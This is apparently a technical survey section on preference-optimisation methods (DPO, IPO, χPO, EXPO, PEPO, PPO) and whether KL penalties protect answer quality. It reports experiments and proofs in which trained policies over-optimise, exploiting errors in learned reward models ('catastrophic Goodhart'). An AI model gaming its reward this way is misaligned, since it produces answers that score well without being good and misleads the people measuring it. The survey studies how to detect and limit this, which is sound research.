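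As the earlier example with an unjudged third answer showed, such a decline does not change DPO's loss if the ratio between the two stored answers stays the same. IPO does not correct this, because although its squared term does not weaken with distance, the code still computes it on stored pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same point, that DPO and IPO control the ratio between two answers but not the probability of each one. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.031, 0.019 and 0.95 has an IPO loss of zero on "A beats B". Its divergence from the reference model is about 2 nats, compared with 0.03 nats for the other zero-loss policy described above.

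In an experiment with four possible actions, Nguyen and colleagues tested how closely the squared term acts like a KL penalty. They computed the best policy for values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1 and compared the direction of the squared term's gradient with that of the true KL gradient. The two were well aligned at high values of $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model. As $\beta$ fell, the alignment weakened quickly, and at some values the squared term pushed the policy away from the reference model.

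### Importance weights

The correction that Nguyen and colleagues propose is to weight the stored pairs so that their average matches what the policy itself would produce. They multiply the loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

A pair's weight $w$ is higher if the policy has become more likely to give its two answers, and lower if it has become less likely to give them. The code caps $w$ because a few pairs could otherwise get very large weights and dominate training. The method needs no new samples, so it takes less compute than estimating a KL penalty during training.

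In the "warmth" example, where training on "A beats B" eventually makes C the most common answer, the weight on the pair starts at 1. It falls to about 0.6 when A reaches its highest probability, 0.09 when C reaches 59%, and 0.008 when C reaches 81%. The pair loses nearly all its influence as the policy moves away from the data, but nothing moves the policy back from C, because C appears in no pair and so has no weight to adjust. The correction therefore slows the drift, but a KL penalty on the policy's own answers could reverse it.

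Nguyen and colleagues tested importance weighting on Llama-3.2-3B, first on Reddit summaries. A gold reward model supplied both the preference labels and the final judgements. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, DPO reached its best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined over the rest of two epochs. Adding a supervised loss or a length penalty did not prevent this. With importance weights, the policy stopped drifting from the reference model at a divergence of about 30 nats, and its win rate kept improving or levelled off. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the weighted policy drifted further than the other methods and still scored higher, so the weights did more than keep the policy close to the reference model.

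The table shows results for other datasets at a $\beta$ of 0.05, after one epoch. The first column gives win rates on Anthropic's dialogues against the dataset's preferred answers, and the other two give scores after training on UltraFeedback. χPO is a version of DPO with a stronger divergence term.

| Method | Anthropic dialogues, GPT-4 judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
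| DPO | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance weights | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

The gains over DPO are small here, and χPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. The correction seems most useful when $\beta$ is low and training is long, which is when DPO itself constrains the model least.

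### EXPO and explicit restraint without new samples

Hu and colleagues also criticise DPO for applying the same restraint to every prompt. They prove that any DPO- or IPO-type loss that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor must make it worse on prompts where the reference model was already optimal. Both losses depend on the policy only through $h$, which is zero at the start of training, and for almost any set of preferences, moving $h$ away from zero can lower the loss.

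Suppose the reference model's probabilities in the three-answer example already match people's preferences, so that people choose A over C 82% of the time. With unlimited labels and $\beta = 1$, DPO still reduces C's probability from 10% to 2.4%. This is a fault if the developer wants the answers to reflect the spread of human tastes, but not if they want the most popular answer every time. An explicit KL penalty would not prevent this reduction, because maximising the true reward with that penalty gives the same policy.

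As an alternative, Hu and colleagues propose two losses under the name EXPO. One adds an explicit divergence term to a preference loss that has no reference model:

$$\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, so developers can estimate it on unlabelled answers sampled once from the reference model. With $\lambda = 1$ and only "A beats B" in the preference data, the loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. Although no labeller has compared C with anything, it keeps its original probability exactly because the unlabelled answers include it. DPO and IPO have no term that holds C at its original probability.

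The other loss sets the target probability that the policy prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ to a weighted average of 1 and the reference model's probability for the pair. One unanimous label therefore no longer requires an infinite gap. In tests with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on film reviews, both losses gave higher win rates than DPO and IPO. The tests changed both the preference loss and the way the policy is restrained, so they do not measure how much the explicit term contributed.

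### Reference models that move during training

A reference model can also fail by keeping the policy close to a poor model for too long. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) update the reference model during training in one of two ways. A soft update mixes a fraction $\alpha$ of the policy's weights into the reference model after every step. A hard update replaces the reference model with the current policy at fixed intervals.

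Each hard update resets $h$ to zero for every pair. In the earlier comparison with SimPO, where $\beta = 2$, a pair moved by 1.10 nats under DPO before its gradient had mostly faded. With three resets, it could move by 4.4 nats in total. The moving reference therefore limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far it can move from the original model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the resets work by restoring curvature to the loss. Under DPO, the loss becomes nearly flat for a pair once its two answers are far apart. If the preferred answer has lost probability by then, the loss can do little to reverse the decline. This hypothesis leaves a question open, because a reset also restores the push that separated the answers. In a toy problem run 100 times, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the data, while versions with a moving reference reduced the probability of those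 sequences.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback. KTO is based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Scores are win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, fixed | AlpacaEval 2, soft | AlpacaEval 2, hard | Arena-Hard, fixed | Arena-Hard, soft | Arena-Hard, hard |
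|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 14.3 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how far Pythia-2.8B policies diverged from the original fine-tuned model. At equal divergence, policies with a moving reference scored higher on qualities such as coherence, correctness and helpfulness, and they lost less quality at large divergences. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes a second comparison, for a method called M-DPO, in which a moving reference model also did better than a fixed one.

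However, the reference model can follow the policy too closely. On Reddit summaries, soft updates with $\alpha = 0.6$ beat ordinary DPO in 46.6% of comparisons and lost in 41.2%. With $\alpha = 0.8$, they won 19.0% and lost 75.4%. Hard updates every 64 steps also did worse than ordinary DPO, while updates every 512 steps did better. At $\alpha = 1$, the reference model would equal the policy before every step, so $h$ would always be zero and the loss would not restrain the policy.

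### How strong the constraint should be

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback using DPO with different values of $\beta$. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the preferred answer a higher probability.

| $\beta$ | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Mistral, pairs ranked correctly (%) | Tulu 2, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Tulu 2, pairs ranked correctly (%) |
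|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.57 | 43.5 | 8.50 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3 | 9.96 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4 | degenerate | 68.0 |

The best values of $\beta$ were 0.01 and 0.02, much lower than the 0.1 in the published recipes for these models. Halving the best value harmed both models. When $\beta$ was lowered from 0.01 to 0.005, the Mistral policy ranked 10 percentage points more of the pairs correctly but gave worse answers, so it had over-optimised the ranking. The Tulu 2 policy degenerated at 0.005.

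Liu and colleagues found a possible cause in the probabilities of individual tokens. As $\beta$ fell, a small group of tokens became far less probable than under the reference model, some by 10 nats on average, or a factor of 22,000. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, and the answers grew longer. A constraint on whole answers can allow such extremes because it limits only the total log ratio, and a few tokens can account for all of that total.

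They also removed the reference model from DPO's loss without adding SimPO's length normalisation or target margin. At its best $\beta$, this version scored 12.84% with Mistral, compared with 16.25% for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. The reference model therefore helped in this loss, even though it could not prevent over-optimisation at low $\beta$.

How much restraint helps also depends on the quality of the reference model. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with a stronger Mistral model as the reference, the best score rose to 20.25% and the best $\beta$ rose a hundredfold to 1.0. This supports Meng and colleagues' suggestion that staying close to a weak model has little benefit. The stronger reference also had to be compatible with the model being trained. With the same reference, Tulu 2 never beat its starting score and degenerated at a $\beta$ of 0.1.

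These experiments show that including a reference model in an offline loss is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. They do not suggest that policies can do without restraint, because quality also fell when $\beta$ was too small or the reference model followed the policy too closely. DPO's failures are also not evidence against an explicit KL penalty on the policy's own answers, which improved on plain DPO in Song and colleagues' summarisation tests. A policy trained with SimPO can therefore match DPO and still be over-optimised.

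## Whether a small KL divergence guarantees quality

DPO often fails to keep the policy close to its reference model, so DPO's failures don't show whether staying close would protect quality. Mathematical results can answer part of this question. Some treat KL divergence as a distance and apply to every policy within a given divergence of the reference model, whether a penalty, a low learning rate or early stopping kept it there. Others apply only to the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. SimPO has no KL penalty, so the argument for its three factors needs a result of the first kind.

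### When the reward error is bounded

Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's error, meaning the learned reward minus the true one. Suppose that for each prompt the errors all lie within a range of width $M$. Moving from the reference model to the policy then changes the average error by at most

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[e(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(x,y)]\Big| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{2}}$$

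The proof has two steps. Training moves a share $v$ of the probability from some answers to others, which changes the average error by at most $Mv$. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, $v$ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

With $M = 1$, the average error of a policy at 0.02 nats can be at most 0.1 higher than the reference model's. The limit rises to 1 at 2 nats and 1.58 at 5 nats. The average cannot change by more than 1, so the inequality gives no information at 5 nats. A sharper inequality, which replaces the square root with $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, still allows a change of 0.997 at 5 nats.

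These divergences are totals for whole answers, and the DPO policies in Song and colleagues' summarisation tests had diverged from the reference policy by 45 to 69 nats. The guarantee therefore covers only policies that remain very close to the reference.

By the same reasoning, if true quality lies between 0 and 1, a policy with a divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference model cannot be more than 0.1 worse on average. This bound doesn't depend on a reward model, so it holds for SimPO too. But it assumes that the policy samples its answers. Many tests instead take the most probable token at each step, and a tiny change in the probabilities can change which token that is. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and training swaps those probabilities, the divergence is 0.0008 nats, yet the chosen answer changes every time.

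A small KL divergence limits the damage from over-optimisation but does not rule it out. In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, while people value A at 0 and B at 1. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 is only 0.05 nats from the reference model, yet its learned reward is 0.15 higher and its true quality is 0.15 lower. The same problem occurs in Rashidinejad and Tian's worst cases, where preference data has unlucky labels and the policy stays within about 0.12 nats of the starting model.

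Close to the reference model, the direction in which quality moves depends on how well the learned reward tracks true quality. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two over the reference model's answers, and $s$ the standard deviation of true quality. For a strong KL penalty, the optimal policy changes average quality by about

$$\rho\, s\, \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

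A stronger KL penalty makes the change in quality smaller but cannot alter its sign. If the reward is negatively correlated with quality, quality falls from the first step. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the harm a faulty reward can do without correcting the reward.

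### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

The limit above depends on $M$, and some errors have no upper bound. A random quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reference model's answers have heavy-tailed rewards with a finite average, then for any target reward and any positive KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence of the reference model.

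Their construction picks a threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of all answers with a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. The relative probabilities of the answers on each side of the threshold stay the same. The answers above the threshold add at least $t \times c/t = c$ to the average reward. If $P(t)$ is the probability that the reference model exceeds the threshold, the divergence is at most about

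$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. The table shows the divergence at $c = 10$ for a heavy tail, $P(t) = 1/t^3$, and an exponential tail, $P(t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Policy's answers above $t$ | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
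| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model in 99.99% of its answers and produces an exploit in the rest. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, average quality can change by at most 0.0001, even though the average reward rises by about 10 or more. More generally, Kwa and colleagues show that if quality is light-tailed, average quality approaches the reference model's as the divergence goes to zero. They call the combination of unlimited reward and no gain in quality "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

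This result concerns KL as a measure of distance. It shows that high reward and low divergence together are no evidence of quality, but it doesn't show that training would find a policy that has both and isn't good. Even in this case, if quality is scored from 0 to 1, a tiny divergence keeps it from falling much. The danger is rare answers that do great harm, for which that scale is misleading.

SimPO is less exposed to extreme rewards than online RLHF is. A preference pair records only which answer was preferred, so an answer with a reward of 100,000 has no more influence on SimPO's loss than one that was only narrowly preferred. An online algorithm uses the reward itself unless developers clip or rescale it. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, although clipping introduces errors when the true value of outcomes is heavy-tailed, as in trading shares.

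### What a penalty achieves when errors have light tails

Kwa and colleagues also prove a theorem about the penalty itself. They assume that the learned reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, that both have light tails, and that quality has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL coefficient $\beta$ falls towards zero.

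The formula for the optimum explains why, provided that the tails fall fast enough for an optimum to exist. If $r$ is quality plus error, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the product of one factor that depends only on quality and another that depends only on error. Because quality and error are independent, the policy selects for quality exactly as it would with a perfect reward. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta = 1$. Average quality rises by 1 whether the error's standard deviation is 0 or 3, but the divergence rises from 0.5 to 5 nats. Errors of this kind therefore increase the KL divergence needed for a given gain in quality, but they don't make quality fall.

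This theorem does not support a strong penalty, because under its assumptions weakening the penalty always helps. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as the reward kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the answer. For example, answers that exploit the reward model may tend to be bad.

An error in the reward can break the guarantee even if it averages zero at every level of quality. In one example, the reward is noisy for answers of middling quality and exact for all others. Almost all the answers with extremely high rewards are middling ones whose rewards were raised by noise, so selecting harder for reward stops improving quality.

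Some developers adjust the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this protects quality when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. In their toy model, a policy can vary its ordinary quality, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme its exploits are. Once the average reward is large, the most efficient way to raise it within a fixed divergence is to make the exploits more extreme and use less of that divergence on ordinary quality. They present this argument as likely, not proven.

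### Tests for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for the Llama texts approximately followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

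Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and Llama's log-probability for it was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Favouring Llama's better-scoring answers would raise the average reward far more at the same divergence.

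These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for the two models. However, the tests do not cover all possible texts, and they measure the tail of the reward, from which Kwa and colleagues infer the tail of the error. Both models also date from 2024 or earlier. More broadly, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL term alone cannot explain why RLHF works despite faulty rewards.

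### Why rare answers need a stronger measure

Light tails leave a more ordinary problem. A reward model may be accurate on most of the data and wrong about a few rare answers, and the policy may learn to give those answers often. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak a measure of this risk, because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. They prefer the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

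$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2$$

KL divergence is never more than twice the chi-squared divergence (defined here with a factor of 1/2), but the chi-squared divergence can be much larger than the KL divergence. A policy that always gives an answer the reference model gave once in a million has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 500,000.

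The chi-squared divergence is useful because it determines how far an error measured on the data can grow under a new policy. Suppose the reference model wrote the data, and let $\bar C(\pi)$ be the average, over the policy's answers, of the ratio of policy probability to reference probability. This average equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$ and is a gentler version of the coverage coefficient, which takes the largest ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

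$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[e(x,y)]\Big| \le \sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(x,y)^2\big]}$$

If the reference model gives an answer once in a million times, and the policy gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves the same, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. The average ratio, however, is about 101, so the reward model's typical error can grow tenfold. If the reward model is wrong by 1 on the rare answer and right on all others, its root-mean-square error on the data is 0.001, and its average error under the policy is 0.01. The chi-squared limit is almost exact here, whereas the KL inequality with $M = 1$ allows an error twenty times as large.

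This inequality uses chi-squared divergence as a distance, so it also holds for SimPO policies. Huang and colleagues also use the divergence as a penalty, which changes the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimum under a KL penalty can make an answer up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as it was before fine-tuning. Under a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL divergence, the factor is at most $1 + R/\beta$.

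Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a once-in-a-million answer a reward of 1 and all others 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum gives that answer 2% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it does so 99.8% of the time. Under the combined penalty with $\beta = 0.05$, the answer appears at most 21 times in a million. But the combined penalty limits a rare answer just as tightly when that answer is the best one.

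### χPO's loss and guarantee

Huang and colleagues built the combined penalty into an offline method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). DPO scores an answer by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. χPO adds the ratio itself:

$$\beta \log z \quad\longrightarrow\quad \beta\,(z + \log z)$$

It also clips the difference between the two answers' scores to the range $[-2R, 2R]$. The logarithm must be kept because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, where the derivation that DPO relies on no longer holds.

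If training makes a preferred answer 20 times as probable and $\beta = 0.05$, its DPO score rises by 0.15 and its χPO score by 1.10. χPO can therefore reach a low loss with a much smaller change in probability. When an answer becomes less probable, χPO's added term changes little, so χPO behaves much like DPO.

The accompanying theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable $\beta$, its average true reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

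$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\bar C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of preference pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $V$ limits the differences between implied rewards. The data need to cover only $\pi^*$, whereas Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO required them to cover all policies. Given enough data, χPO should never end up much worse than the reference model it starts from, because that model covers itself perfectly.

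Huang and colleagues give an example in which DPO's shortfall shrinks only as $1/\log n$ for every choice of $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, a million preference pairs would leave a shortfall of 0.07 for DPO and 0.001 for χPO. In this example, DPO over-optimises when $\beta$ is small and learns too little when it is large. Adding a supervised loss to DPO doesn't fix the problem, which limits the earlier argument that such a loss guards against the worst plausible reward.

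The theorem makes strong assumptions, namely that the answers come from the reference model and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of a policy that developers do not know. The factor $e^{2R}$ also grows with the maximum reward $R$, from 7.4 at $R = 1$ to about 22,000 at $R = 5$.

The proof also assumes that implied rewards stay within a range set by $V$ for all answers, but the clip in the loss acts only on the stored pairs. In the "warmth" example, where training on "A beats B" eventually favours the unjudged answer C, a clip at 2 with $\beta = 0.1$ takes effect only once C has nearly all the probability. If $V$ were also 2, the assumption would exclude that policy, but the loss would not prevent it.

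### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, χPO and DPO differed by less than the uncertainty in the win rates. χPO tolerated long training and a small $\beta$, whereas DPO collapsed under them. χPO still over-optimised somewhat, since its win rate at the larger $\beta$ fell by 8.5 points between one epoch and four. The same $\beta$ also restrains χPO more strongly than DPO, so DPO collapsed partly because $\beta$ was too small for it.

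Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce these results, but they do not say which models, settings or code they used, so readers cannot tell whether the method or the attempt was at fault. They also could not reproduce DPO baselines on Anthropic's dialogues, which shows how much such comparisons can depend on the implementation.

Other groups have trained χPO successfully, though with mixed results. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, it beat DPO on one of three benchmarks. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports training with χPO on UltraFeedback. At the best epoch, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's in 70.7% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons for a Llama model and 82.8% for a Mistral model. UltraFeedback's answers came from various other models,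 including GPT-4, so χPO's guarantee did not apply to these runs.

Barla and colleagues designed an alternative, PEPO, that does not require the answers to come from the reference model. It trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree. In its basic form, PEPO adjusts the policies' probabilities for an answer to make them comparable, then gives the answer a probability proportional to the lowest of these. An exploit that only one policy has learned from a few unlucky labels therefore almost disappears.

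PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral. Its win rate levelled off with further training, while DPO's rose for a few epochs and then dropped. PEPO's guarantee, like χPO's, depends on the coverage of a single policy. But the bound also grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible answers, so it is far too large to give a useful guarantee for a real language model. PEPO still uses a KL term in its derivation, but it adds caution about the reward. The results fit the view that correcting the reward can help more than tightening the KL constraint.

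### Reward shift and clipped penalties

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses online RLHF as developers run it, with a learned reward and an estimated KL penalty. It compares the penalised objective that developers measure with the one they would measure if they knew the true reward and the exact KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1, the two differ by at most the sum of three errors. The first comes from using a limited sample of prompts and answers, the second from clipping the KL estimate, and the third from reward shift, which occurs when the policy's answers differ from those used to train the reward model.

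The reward-shift error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is the square root of the average probability ratio, as in Huang and colleagues' analysis, but it also includes changes in the prompts. This part of the bound therefore depends on distance measured by chi-squared divergence rather than KL divergence. The KL penalty cancels out of this term because both objectives contain it, so it can reduce the error only indirectly, by leading training to a policy with better coverage. A low learning rate might do the same.

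Tang and colleagues also split the coverage factor into a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor quantifies the benefit of broad data. If a subject accounts for 20% of the prompts in use but only 1% of those in the preference data, the prompt factor is about 2.2, so the reward model's typical error could slightly more than double even if the policy had not changed.

The clipping term concerns the penalty. Estimates of the KL divergence can vary wildly because a few sampled answers have extreme log ratios, so some training code limits each log ratio to a threshold $\tau$. Let $\ell$ be the log ratio of a sampled answer. Clipping can distort the objective by up to

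$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\max(0,\ |\ell| - \tau)\big]$$

Collecting more samples does not reduce this error. Clipping also weakens the penalty on answers that have moved furthest from the reference model. In the earlier example, a fifth of the policy's answers began with "Great" and then diverged by 50 nats. If each of those answers exceeds a clipping threshold of 10 nats, clipping cuts the measured divergence from about 10.1 to 1.9 nats, and they can drift further without increasing the penalty.

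Tang and colleagues recommend a threshold that clips a larger share of answers when the sample is small. With 1,000 prompts, one answer to each and 95% confidence, their rule clips the most extreme 19%. With 10,000 prompts and four answers to each, it clips about 4%. The rule minimises their bound on the measurement error, but that does not necessarily produce the best policy. They did not test the rule in training.

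*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) derives guarantees for the penalised objective when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, however much data it receives. These guarantees compare the policy with the best one under the same penalty, so they do not show that a policy trained without the penalty would do as well at the same divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the theory of penalised training to a family of divergences that includes KL in both directions, and *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to noisy and private preference labels.

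A KL divergence that is safe for one model may also be unsafe for another. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models online without a KL penalty, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at divergences that did no immediate harm to the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. They ran each setting only once, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model's different result may be due to chance.

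## Training on the policy's own samples with and without the penalty

The most direct test of an explicit penalty is to train a policy online twice, once with the penalty and once without. Two groups have done roughly this with learned rewards, and their results seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping earlier. Çağatan and Akgün found that training was stable with the penalty and often failed without it.

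### Gold scores at equal divergence

Gao and colleagues worked in the InstructGPT setting, mostly with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters. A gold reward model stood in for human judgement. In each pair of the policy's answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

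They optimised against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, without any change to the policy's weights. For PPO, the gold scores followed the curve that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to DPO, $d\,(a - b \ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, they followed

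$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Each method has its own constants $a$ and $b$, and the starting policy's score is zero. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats when choosing from 1,000 answers and 10 nats when choosing from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

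For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted all the proxy reward models, while $b$ fell as they grew. The gold score therefore peaks at a higher divergence with a better reward model. With $a = 1$, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, so no single divergence is safe for all reward models. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence. This counts against the idea that large models are inherently resistant to over-optimisation, although Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

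"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL coefficients. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, and levelled off when the penalty was strong. But the gold score at a given divergence was the same in all the runs, so the penalty affected only how far the policy diverged. The paper therefore compares its effect to early stopping.

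The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* helps explain this. For a suitable coefficient, maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to maximising the same reward within a fixed KL distance of the reference model. The penalty therefore pushes the policy towards as much proxy reward as possible per nat of KL divergence, and if the proxy is wrong, the extra reward need not reflect better answers.

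Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Their gold standard was a neural network with the same architecture as the proxies, so the two may share errors that people would notice. If so, the experiments would understate over-optimisation.

Based on the fitted curve, collecting new labels could help more than a penalty. If developers divide the same distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on new labels at each stage, the predicted gold score rises by $b\,d \ln k$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the highest predicted score in a single stage is 1.79, and four stages over the same distance would give 4.28. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same across stages and that the distances covered in each stage add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

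### How PPO limits each update

A PPO run without a KL penalty still has a restraint. PPO generates a batch of answers with the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on that batch. For each token, let $u$ be its present probability divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the answer. Let $\hat A$ be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

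$$\min\!\big(u\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token in a good answer has no further influence on training once its probability has risen by 20%. A token in a bad answer has none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

Each time the policy generates a new batch, every probability ratio resets to 1, so clipping limits how far the policy moves per batch but not how far it moves in total. Ten increases of 20% multiply a token's probability by about 6, and fifty multiply it by about 9,100. An explicit KL penalty is always based on the distance from the same frozen model, so the penalty keeps increasing as the policy moves away.

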